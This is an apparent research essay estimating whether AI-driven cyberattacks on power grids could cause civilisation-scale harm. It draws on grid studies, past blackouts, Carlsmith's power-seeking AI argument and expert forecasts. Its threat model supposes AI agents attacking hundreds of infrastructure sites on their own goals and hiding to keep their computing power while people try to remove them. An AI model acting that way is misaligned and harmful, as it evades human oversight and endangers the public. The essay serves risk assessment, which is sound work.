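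Experts disagree about how many targets an attacker would need to hit. Knake mentions a scenario in which disrupting nine transformers causes widespread outages, while GovAI's scenario requires attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Duration probably explains part of the difference, since a few well-chosen failures on a day of very high demand might start a large blackout but would not necessarily keep it going for a week.

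The models are also unreliable. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University say that much of this work uses synthetic or outdated grids, and that different ways of simulating routine operations often produce conflicting results. Most studies also examine a grid that is running normally, although weaknesses often appear only when it is under stress. These problems make any precise count of the targets an attacker would need somewhat doubtful.

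### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to run their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. After a total blackout, engineers begin with the few that can start unaided, such as some hydroelectric dams and gas turbines. They use these to start larger stations nearby, and connect just enough customers to use up the power. They build several small grids this way, synchronise them and join them. If they connect too many customers at once, the new grid may collapse, forcing them to start again.

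The UK Cabinet Office estimates on its *Cyber attack* page that small pockets of customers would get intermittent power within a few hours and that a significant proportion of demand would be met again within a few days. Full restoration could take up to seven days. But if equipment is damaged, critical services might take several months to recover, and the Cabinet Office warns that a cyberattack could make recovery slower than expected.

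Spain and Portugal recovered much faster in April 2025, when both countries' mainland grids collapsed after voltages rose out of control. Operators used hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco to restore nearly all supplies within about 16 hours. They had undamaged equipment, neighbours with working grids, and nobody trying to stop them. An attacker who remained in the control systems could make restoration far slower.

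Damage to large transformers is the main reason a blackout might last for months. These machines change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances. The biggest weigh hundreds of tonnes, and moving a large transformer can require a special railway wagon. Manufacturers build them to order, often for one site, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says they can take years to replace.

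Not every customer behind a broken transformer would wait years for power, because utilities keep some spares, share them with one another, and can often route power around a missing unit. Losing ten transformers might leave a region short of power for a long time without causing a total blackout. Losing several hundred at once would be much worse, because the world's factories could not quickly make that many replacements. No publicly known cyberattack has destroyed even one large grid transformer.

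### What stands in the attacker's way

GovAI examines two ways an attacker could keep 100 million people without power for a week. The attacker could physically damage critical equipment, which engineers would have to repair or bypass before power could return. Or the attacker could trigger a cascading blackout and prolong it, in practice by repeatedly disrupting the restart.

GovAI found no single technical step that would stop an attacker on either route. The main obstacle is organisational, because the attacker has to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

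Relying on this obstacle is worrying if AI agents are good at doing many things at once. The Center for AI Safety describes an argument from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, that AI could supply the labour needed to attack American wastewater systems. Such an attack takes a great deal of labour because the systems are spread over so many separate facilities. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can already work on one target.

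A grid attack would take more than a large number of agents, though. The agents would also have to learn how each site works, stay hidden there, and have access to more sites than the attack requires. Suppose 50 sites must fail together and each attempt has a 50% chance of working. The attacker would need access to about 113 sites to have a 90% chance of success, and each extra site would increase the risk of being noticed. If the attempts tend to fail together, for example because all the sites install the same software fix that week, even 113 might not be enough.

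AI companies often set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model must have extra protections. GovAI concludes that companies should not base expensive safeguards on the $100 billion scenario alone, because a model that could help less skilled people carry out such a grid attack would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. The most capable states may already be able to mount such an attack, but in peacetime they seem to hold back for fear of retaliation or escalation, so it is unclear how much AI would add to the danger from them.

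Former US officials also stress the threat of retaliation. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, said the United States would not necessarily respond "only in cyberspace". But he also said that a state already inside food or water systems might lose control of an AI agent and accidentally cause an outage. The threat of retaliation can't prevent such an accident, although an accident is unlikely to hit hundreds of well-chosen sites at once and then obstruct the repairs.

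### Why $10 billion is much easier

GovAI considers a $10 billion attack "qualitatively easier" and a more useful basis for thresholds. At $143 per person per day, an attacker could cause $10 billion in damage by cutting off 10 million people for a week or 70 million for a day.

The one-day version matters because even an undamaged grid may take about a day to restart, so an attacker would only have to start a cascading failure, without damaging anything or hindering the engineers who restore power. The 2003 blackout, which was an accident, came close to this, with a cost that Knake puts at $4 billion to $10 billion.

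An attack on a single city would usually fall well short of civilisation-scale harm. Edward Oughton, who has studied attacks on London's electricity networks, told UK Construction Media that such attacks could affect 1.5 million people or more and cost about £111 million a day. At that rate, losses would take three months to reach £10 billion.

Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* reports a security vendor's higher estimates for attacks through large grid-connected batteries. In Texas, an attack would cut power to 30 million people and cost $12 billion to $65 billion. In Britain, it would cut power to 67 million and cost £2 billion to £10 billion. The cost per person is at least $400 in Texas but no more than about £150 in Britain, so the estimates must rest on very different assumptions about duration or damage. The vendor also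 has a commercial interest in the threat. Still, both ranges are around the size that GovAI thinks deserves more attention.

### Why Lloyd's reached a higher figure

The most widely quoted estimate for a grid attack is older and much larger. *Business Blackout* (2015), a joint report by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a scenario in which hackers cut off power to 93 million people. They prepare for many months, then damage 50 generators in the north-eastern United States on a summer day, or 100 in the extreme version.

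The table shows the three versions. Person-days are 93 million people multiplied by the average number of days Lloyd's expected the region to be without power.

| Version | Time until 90% of power is back | Person-days without power | Direct losses | US output lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 2 weeks | 352 million | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| Middle | 3 weeks | 751 million | $130 billion | $544 billion |
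| Extreme | 4 weeks | 1,286 million | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

The middle version is close to GovAI's scenario in person-days, but its headline cost is more than five times as high. Most of the gap comes from the last column. Lloyd's assumes that exports from the blacked-out area stop completely and that consumption and labour productivity there fall by half. It then uses an economic model to estimate how the shock would affect the whole country for five years, which roughly quadruples the cost.

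The direct losses are also high, at $173 per person-day in 2015 dollars, or perhaps $240 today. That is about equal to the region's entire daily output per person in 2015, although some businesses would have kept working. Lloyd's counts lost sales revenue, which is larger than lost output because it counts some goods more than once. The price of a loaf, for example, includes flour that the mill has already sold to the baker.

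*Integrated Infrastructure* (Kelly, Leverett and colleagues, 2016), a later study of an attack on Britain's electricity network, shows the same pattern. According to ITRC, a British infrastructure research group, it put direct losses to businesses at £11.6 billion to £85.5 billion and lost output over five years at £49 billion to £442 billion. The study came from the same Cambridge centre as the Lloyd's scenario, so it is not independent support for the method.

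GovAI's figure seems more realistic for a week-long blackout that ends in full recovery. The 2003 blackout was shorter, but it had no obvious effect on American output in the following years. The Lloyd's figures would be more realistic if companies moved away afterwards or people stopped trusting the grid.

The length of the Lloyd's blackout can also be questioned. The 50 generators provide only about a tenth of the region's power, so most of its power stations survive. Lloyd's says some areas have no power for up to two weeks partly because companies are afraid to reconnect before they know what destroyed the generators.

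Companies do sometimes behave this way. Colonial Pipeline stopped its fuel pipeline for about five days in 2021, although the hackers had reached only its office computers. But companies would be under enormous pressure to restore power to New York, and most would probably take the risk within days if nothing else broke. They would have a much better reason to wait if the attacker struck again each time they reconnected.

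Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but judged it likely enough to fall within the once-in-200-years benchmark that insurers must be able to withstand. Ruffle (2015), who led the Cambridge project, compared it with New York's big power cuts between 1965 and 2012. None of those cuts deprived the city of more than the equivalent of 2.8 full days of power. The average in the mildest version of the Lloyd's scenario is 3.8 days, for a region with nearly 12 times as many people.

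### What real blackouts have done

Accidents and storms have caused far worse blackouts than hackers have.

| Blackout | People without power | How long it lasted | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern US and Ontario, August 2003 | About 50 million | Mostly under 2 days; 4 days in a few places | About 90 in New York City |
| Texas, February 2021 | About 10 million | Up to 4 days | 246 officially, from the storm and the power cuts |
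| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | More than 50 million | Up to about 16 hours | At least 8 reported |
| Puerto Rico, from September 2017 | 3.3 million | Months; nearly a year for the last homes | 2,975 by February 2018, from the hurricane and its aftermath |

The figure for New York comes from the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell, who compared deaths during the blackout with the number normally expected. This method includes deaths that officials often miss, such as those that happened because a lift was out of order or a clinic was closed. Nobody has made an equally careful count for every blackout in the table, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

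The harm from a power cut depends heavily on the weather. In Texas, a winter storm froze power stations and gas supplies, and the grid operator cut off millions of homes to prevent a total collapse. About two-thirds of the officially counted deaths were from cold, and BuzzFeed News estimated that the true toll was around 700. Early estimates put the economic cost at $80 billion to $130 billion, as much as in GovAI's scenario, though only about a tenth as many people were cut off. Those estimates include burst pipes and other storm damage. Even so, an attacker who waited for a severe freeze could do far more harm than GovAI's average of $143 a day suggests.

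Texas also came within minutes of losing its whole grid, according to the grid's operator, which thought restoring it could have taken weeks. A grid that close to failure would be much easier to bring down than the grids in most models.

Blackouts have rarely led to the breakdown of public order that people expect. Johansmeyer (2025) compared several of them and found no significant civil unrest. But in New York in July 1977, people looted more than 1,600 shops in a single night, though the city recovered order within about a day. None of the American and European blackouts in the table lasted long enough to show what people would do after three weeks without reliable food or water.

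The closest precedent is Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the grid in September 2017. Nishant Kishore and colleagues surveyed households there and found that, by the end of the year, households had gone an average of 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage. About a third of the deaths the households reported followed delayed or interrupted medical care. The island's government kept working and most people stayed fed, but the island depended on fuel, food and repair crews from the mainland.

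### From a disaster to civilisation-scale harm

Puerto Rico suffered for months but could still feed, govern and rebuild itself. Civilisation-scale harm would require something worse, and more of the same damage may not be enough. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that the start of a failure, its spread and the loss of any realistic recovery each need a separate explanation. They are mainly concerned with permanent collapse, a stricter standard than several years of breakdown, but the same reasoning applies to both. Even if an AI could start a blackout, people might still be able to restore power.

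If the whole United States lost power for a year, the total would be about 124 billion person-days without electricity, roughly 177 times GovAI's scenario and 2.2 million times the Ukrainian blackout of 2015. After a local disaster, crews and diesel come from places that still have electricity. In a national blackout, no part of the country would have electricity, so foreign countries would have to supply far more help than they did in any previous emergency.

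*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses Puerto Rico to estimate the cost of a failure on this scale. It then applies the damage from Hurricane Maria, about $90 billion or 87% of the island's annual output, to the entire United States, where 87% of annual output is now about $28 trillion. This comparison probably overstates the physical damage, because the hurricane destroyed houses and roads that a cyberattack would leave intact. It may understate the effect of having no unaffected area to turn to for help.

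Ukraine offers better evidence about a persistent attacker. Russia has repeatedly bombed Ukrainian power stations and substations since October 2022. By 2024 the country had lost well over half of its pre-war generating capacity to bombing and occupation. Ukrainians endured long power cuts, but their government, army and food supply kept working. The rest of Europe supplied electricity and equipment, and Ukrainian engineers became very good at repairs. An AI attacking many countries might cut off that outside help, but it would also have to do as much damage as missiles.

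### Would a year without power kill most Americans?

The most alarming claim about blackouts is that a year without electricity would kill up to 90% of Americans. It comes from debates about electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploded high above a country. The pulse can disrupt electronics and power lines over a vast area.

At a congressional hearing in July 2008, Representative Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's *One Second After*, a then-unpublished novel in which 90% of Americans are dead a year after such an attack. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, chair of a commission Congress had set up to study the threat, replied that it was in the correct range. Peter Pry, who had served on the commission's staff, and others later repeated the figure to Congress as the commission's estimate.

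Graham acknowledged that no country of 300 million people had ever lost its infrastructure. He reasoned that about 30 million Americans, close to the country's population in 1860, could probably survive in a mainly rural economy. He was guessing how many people the land could support without modern technology, and didn't calculate how many would die in a year, or how quickly. The commission's 2008 report on infrastructure warned that many people could die, but gave no calculation behind the 90% figure.

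The guess also leaves out the grain that modern Americans would still have. An ordinary American maize harvest is about 380 million tonnes. At 2,300 calories per person a day, that would feed the whole population for more than four years, though most of it now goes to animals, fuel and exports. People would starve if nobody could move the grain, so the outcome would depend heavily on diesel, railways and roads.

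If the whole United States suffered deaths at the same rate as Puerto Rico did up to February 2018, about 300,000 people would die, a thousandth of the number in the 90% claim. This is almost certainly too low for a year-long national blackout, because Puerto Rico had outside help and got some power back within weeks. The true number could be in the millions, particularly if clean water and medicines ran out, but nobody has enough evidence to estimate it confidently.

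The bigger weakness is the assumption that a cyberattack could cause a year-long national blackout. Experts dispute whether even a nuclear pulse could cause one. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, concluded in 2019 that a pulse could black out several states but would probably not bring down the national grid. A cyberattack would also leave most equipment without a network connection working, including many diesel generators and older lorries.

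People also don't need the whole electricity supply to survive. Drinking-water and sewage plants use only a few per cent of US electricity. If engineers restored a tenth of the supply and could direct it where they wanted, they could run the water system and have power left for hospitals, refineries and food warehouses. *Weathering the Storm* (2026), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, proposes boundaries for "strategic power islands" within the US grid. If such islands could run on their own, an attacker who wanted to destroy the country would have to keep nearly all of them dark for months. Blacking out 100 million people for a week would not be enough, and nobody has come close to doing even that.

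## What would have to be true, and how likely the whole chain is

Keeping a whole country without power for months is only the last step in the full scenario. In 2025 Chin described a "notable lack" of step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its present abilities to a catastrophe. For an attack on infrastructure, the main steps come from the five premises behind the forecasts. Splitting the fifth in two gives six conditions, and researchers could gather evidence on each separately.

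1. AI agents can run long attacks unaided. They would have to break into hundreds of defended networks and stay there for weeks with no person directing them. A good test would use many networks whose defenders can warn one another, which no public test has done yet.
2. The agents have an order or a reason to attack. Either people tell them to bring down a society, or they damage infrastructure because it serves their own goals. The unordered break-ins of 2026 stopped well short of this.
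3. They keep their computing power while people hunt them. Enough copies must go on running for months after cloud companies and governments have started looking. A data-centre company could check part of this by letting test agents hide on its machines and timing how long its staff take to remove them.
4. They reach control systems at many sites. They would have to stop or damage equipment at hundreds of working plants within a few days, with staff present. Booz Allen's laboratory test covered only one model factory.
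5. The failures spread. The blackout must cover nearly all of a country, which in the United States means three separate grids, and it must also stop water, fuel and communications. Grid operators can simulate some of this, though imperfectly.
6. Recovery fails for months. Engineers must be unable to restore even the small share of supply that would keep water, hospitals and food distribution going, and foreign help must not make up the difference. Drills in which engineers restart part of a grid while a mock attacker interferes would provide some evidence.

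The last two are separate because a failure can spread a long way without lasting, as it did in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

### Which conditions a smaller or deliberate attack needs

A state that released the system on purpose would meet condition 2 immediately. It could run the system in its own data centres, where no foreign company could cut it off. Condition 3 would then matter only if the victim disabled those data centres or the state lost control of the system. The state's hackers and spies could help with conditions 1 and 4. They could do much less about conditions 5 and 6, which depend mostly on the victim's grid and its engineers.

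Less would have to be true for a smaller disaster to happen. The last two columns of the table are for a blackout that affects 100 million people for a week and one that affects 70 million people for a day.

| Condition | A state releases it on purpose | $100 billion blackout | $10 billion blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Long attacks unaided | Easier, because people can help | Needed | Needed, against fewer targets |
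| 2. Order or reason | Met | Needed | Needed |
| 3. Computing power | Falls away while the state runs it | Needed for about a week, or less if equipment breaks | Falls away |
| 4. Control systems | Easier, with help from spies | Needed at dozens to hundreds of sites | Needed at enough sites to start a cascade |
| 5. Spread | Needed | Needed within one grid | Needed within one grid |
| 6. No recovery for months | Needed | Falls away | Falls away |

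An attack on office networks, like NotPetya or the worm that Lloyd's imagined, could do as much damage without meeting condition 4. Amodei's botnet would need conditions 1 to 3 but none of the last three. A probability for "a catastrophic AI cyberattack" therefore means very little unless the forecaster says how large an attack must be to count.

### How Carlsmith turned a chain into a number

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is the best-known attempt to put a probability on a chain of this kind, though it concerns AI takeover in general. Carlsmith, a philosopher, broke the argument into six premises, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the results. The table shows the figures from his original version of April 2021, with the premises shortened.

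| What happens by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building an aligned version is much harder than building a misaligned one that people would still want to use | 40% | 21% |
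| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities one step at a time shows how likely the process is to get partway. On these figures, misaligned AI had about a 14% chance of doing more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070, roughly two and a half times its chance of disempowering humanity. The same method, applied to the six conditions for an infrastructure attack, would estimate the chance of intermediate outcomes, such as a national blackout that engineers then repair.

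Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10%. Small changes in the individual probabilities can move the result that far. Raising each of the first five by 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, doubles the product. He offers the numbers to communicate his best guesses and make disagreements more productive, which seems the right way to read them. He is also not estimating the probability of an infrastructure attack, because an AI could take power without causing a blackout.

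### The objection to long chains

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure "much too low". His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general problem the "multiple stage fallacy". Someone can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability.

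One cause is that people forget to account for the earlier stages. Someone judging condition 3 should imagine a world in which agents have already broken into hundreds of defended networks. Those agents would be much more capable than today's, so they would also be better at keeping their computing power.

Carlsmith also acknowledges that people are reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the result. He adds that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, so he regards an estimate based on them as a lower bound.

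The number of premises also depends partly on how a writer chooses to divide the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) rearranges Carlsmith's argument into a different set of claims. One is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, which Carlsmith does not list as a separate premise.

### A worked example

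The following numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the risk.

If the six conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all six is 1.6%. If each has an 80% chance, it is 26%. Two people who disagree moderately about each condition can therefore differ by a factor of about 17 on the whole chain.

Now suppose that all six conditions depend on one unknown, such as how far attacking AI gets ahead of defenders. There is a 50% chance that this unknown makes every condition 90% likely, and a 50% chance that it makes every condition 10% likely. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but all six hold 53% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second, so the chance of the whole chain is now about 27%.

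A single unknown probably wouldn't affect all six conditions this strongly. AI's abilities matter most for conditions 1, 3 and 4, while conditions 5 and 6 depend more on grid design, spare parts and the weather. If the unknown affected only conditions 1, 3 and 4, and the other three remained independent at 50%, the chance of all six being true would be about 4.6%.

Some conditions also work against each other. An AI running in the country it attacks could lose its own electricity, so meeting condition 5 makes condition 3 harder to meet. If this reduced the probability of condition 3 from 50% to 20%, with everything else independent, the probability of the whole chain would fall from 1.6% to 0.6%. Treating the conditions as independent can therefore overstate the risk as well as understate it.

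The steps may also be less sequential than a chain suggests. Chin distinguishes linear risks from those in which small failures interact. For example, a telephone outage slows repairs to the grid, and the longer blackout then prolongs the telephone outage. Conditions 5 and 6 could reinforce each other in this way.

Several chains of events may lead to the same collapse. One could start with a weapon that a state releases, another with an attack that nobody ordered. A forecaster should estimate the probability of each chain and then add them, subtracting any overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against putting every route into one multiplication, and they decline to give a probability.

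A chain of conditions cannot be more likely than its least likely step, however the conditions are related. Someone who gives condition 6 only a 2% chance, even after the other five have come true, can give that route to collapse at most a 2% chance, no matter how capable AI becomes at hacking. Forecasters of civilisation-scale harm would therefore learn more from studying recovery than from another test of whether a model can break into an office network.

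### What experts expect by 2030

No one seems to have published a probability for the full scenario, in which an AI acting alone brings down a society by attacking its infrastructure. Existing forecasts cover broader categories or much smaller disasters.

The most detailed forecast comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses,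 or equally serious harm in areas such as democracy and privacy.

The average probability of catastrophic harm from the category that includes cyberattacks was 21% if companies and governments carried on as before, and 12% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. That category also covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so nobody can tell how much of the 21% comes from cyberattacks. Another category, dangerous capabilities, includes AI systems that spread by themselves and doesn't require a human attacker. Its figures were nearly identical, at 21.5% and 12%.

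The $100 billion threshold is far below civilisation-scale harm, and some experts may have counted many smaller losses towards it. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, so five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion even without a large attack.

Taken together, the answers look high. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. If those 18 were independent, there would be at least an 85% chance of one or more such catastrophes by 2030. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this combined probability, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated, which would make the combined probability lower. They also note that their participants were not chosen for their forecasting record and may worry about AI more than other experts do.

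### What forecasters expect by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The published summary gives median answers but not the number of participants.

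For one question, forecasters estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI accidentally introduced into critical infrastructure.

This is a low bar, since the crash of one airliner could meet it. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it ever happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives a chance of roughly 16% that it happens by then. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure, 21% by 2030, to a single category of risk with a much higher death threshold. A difference that large suggests the answers depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded.

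The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The table shows the median expert's answers. In the slow case, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
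|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures cover every way AI might kill people, including engineered diseases, so they are too broad to serve as estimates of the risk from an infrastructure attack. They also exclude any disaster that kills less than 10% of the world's population, or about 830 million people. The collapse of the United States would not count even if the disputed claim that 90% of Americans would die came true, because the toll would be less than 4% of the world's population.

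Civilisation-scale harm to one large country therefore falls between the two events FRI asked about in severity. Experts put the chance by 2050 at 62% for the smaller event and between 1% and 5% for the larger one, depending on how fast AI improves. Most of the probability they assign to a serious AI disaster is for something well short of a global catastrophe, but their answers don't show how much of it is for the collapse of a single society.

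The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked predictions that 169 people made in 2022. On 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. This is a reason not to dismiss either group, but accuracy over three years is weak evidence of skill at predicting something that has never happened.

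### A question on a forecasting platform

The closest question on a forecasting platform is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). It covered attacks on critical infrastructure in the G20's 19 member countries from 19 December 2025 to 1 July 2026. An attack could qualify by causing a two-hour service outage or losses above $1 million, provided that credible sources said it made substantial use of AI and linked it to a state.

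The 67 forecasters finished at 4%, but that figure is not very informative because it dates from just before the deadline, when they could see that no qualifying attack had occurred. The outcome is better evidence. For about six months, no publicly known attack met a fairly low standard.

The July attacks on Minnesota's water systems and a British power plant came after the deadline. On present evidence they would not have counted anyway, because nobody has publicly linked them to AI. An attack that did use AI can go uncounted in questions like this if investigators never find out which tools the attackers used.

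### Combining scenarios with insurance estimates

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk of disasters that have no precedent. It argues that analysts of advanced AI lack probabilities for some events and that nobody has yet imagined others. Relying on past events leaves out everything that is possible but hasn't happened.

Their model is American terrorism insurance. The government describes a hypothetical attack to insurers in detail and asks what it would cost them. One example is a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the wind blowing to the north-east.

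Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write similar accounts of AI disasters, including which human or machine acts at each stage and what could have prevented the outcome. A separate group of underwriters, who price insurance, would estimate how often each event might happen and how much it would cost, and update those estimates as real incidents occurred. The agency would combine and publish the results, then write the next scenario.

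The calculation multiplies each event's yearly frequency by its average cost and adds up the results, for both real and imagined events. For example, using invented frequencies, if the world suffers one $10 billion attack every ten years, and underwriters give a $100 billion attack a 1% chance per year and a $1 trillion attack a 0.1% chance, each of the three adds $1 billion to the expected yearly loss, for a total of $3 billion. An analyst who counted only past attacks would get $1 billion, and one who informally allowed for half of the imagined losses would get $2 billion.

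Applied to infrastructure, the method would make forecasters spell out what they usually assume, including which substations fail, how the AI reaches their controls, what the weather is like and how many spare transformers are available. Engineers could then dispute a particular step. Lloyd's did part of this in 2015. It described a scenario in detail and estimated the losses carefully, but judged the likelihood much less rigorously.

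Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to be independent of each other, which seems wise because people who spend months on a scenario may come to find it plausible. Detail can also mislead underwriters. A bomb at one street corner is easier to picture than a bomb somewhere in a city, but it is much less likely. The agency would need many scenarios to cover the different ways an attack could happen, and would have to avoid counting the same risk twice.

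Underwriters also have no past claims to check their estimates against. Carpenter and colleagues treat this in their basic model as random error that averages out to zero, which makes the result less certain without biasing it upward or downward. They separately consider the case where underwriters are too frightened. Shared mistakes seem a serious problem here, since everyone involved would be reading the same AI forecasts and the same short history of attacks.

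The method seems best suited to disasters of $10 billion to $100 billion, where insurers have some experience of business interruption and can compare a scenario with real blackouts. Insurance losses are a poor measure of a collapse in which insurers could no longer pay. To estimate the harm from such a collapse, the agency would also need grid engineers and emergency planners who could judge how long people would go without water, fuel and food while an attacker kept interfering with repairs.
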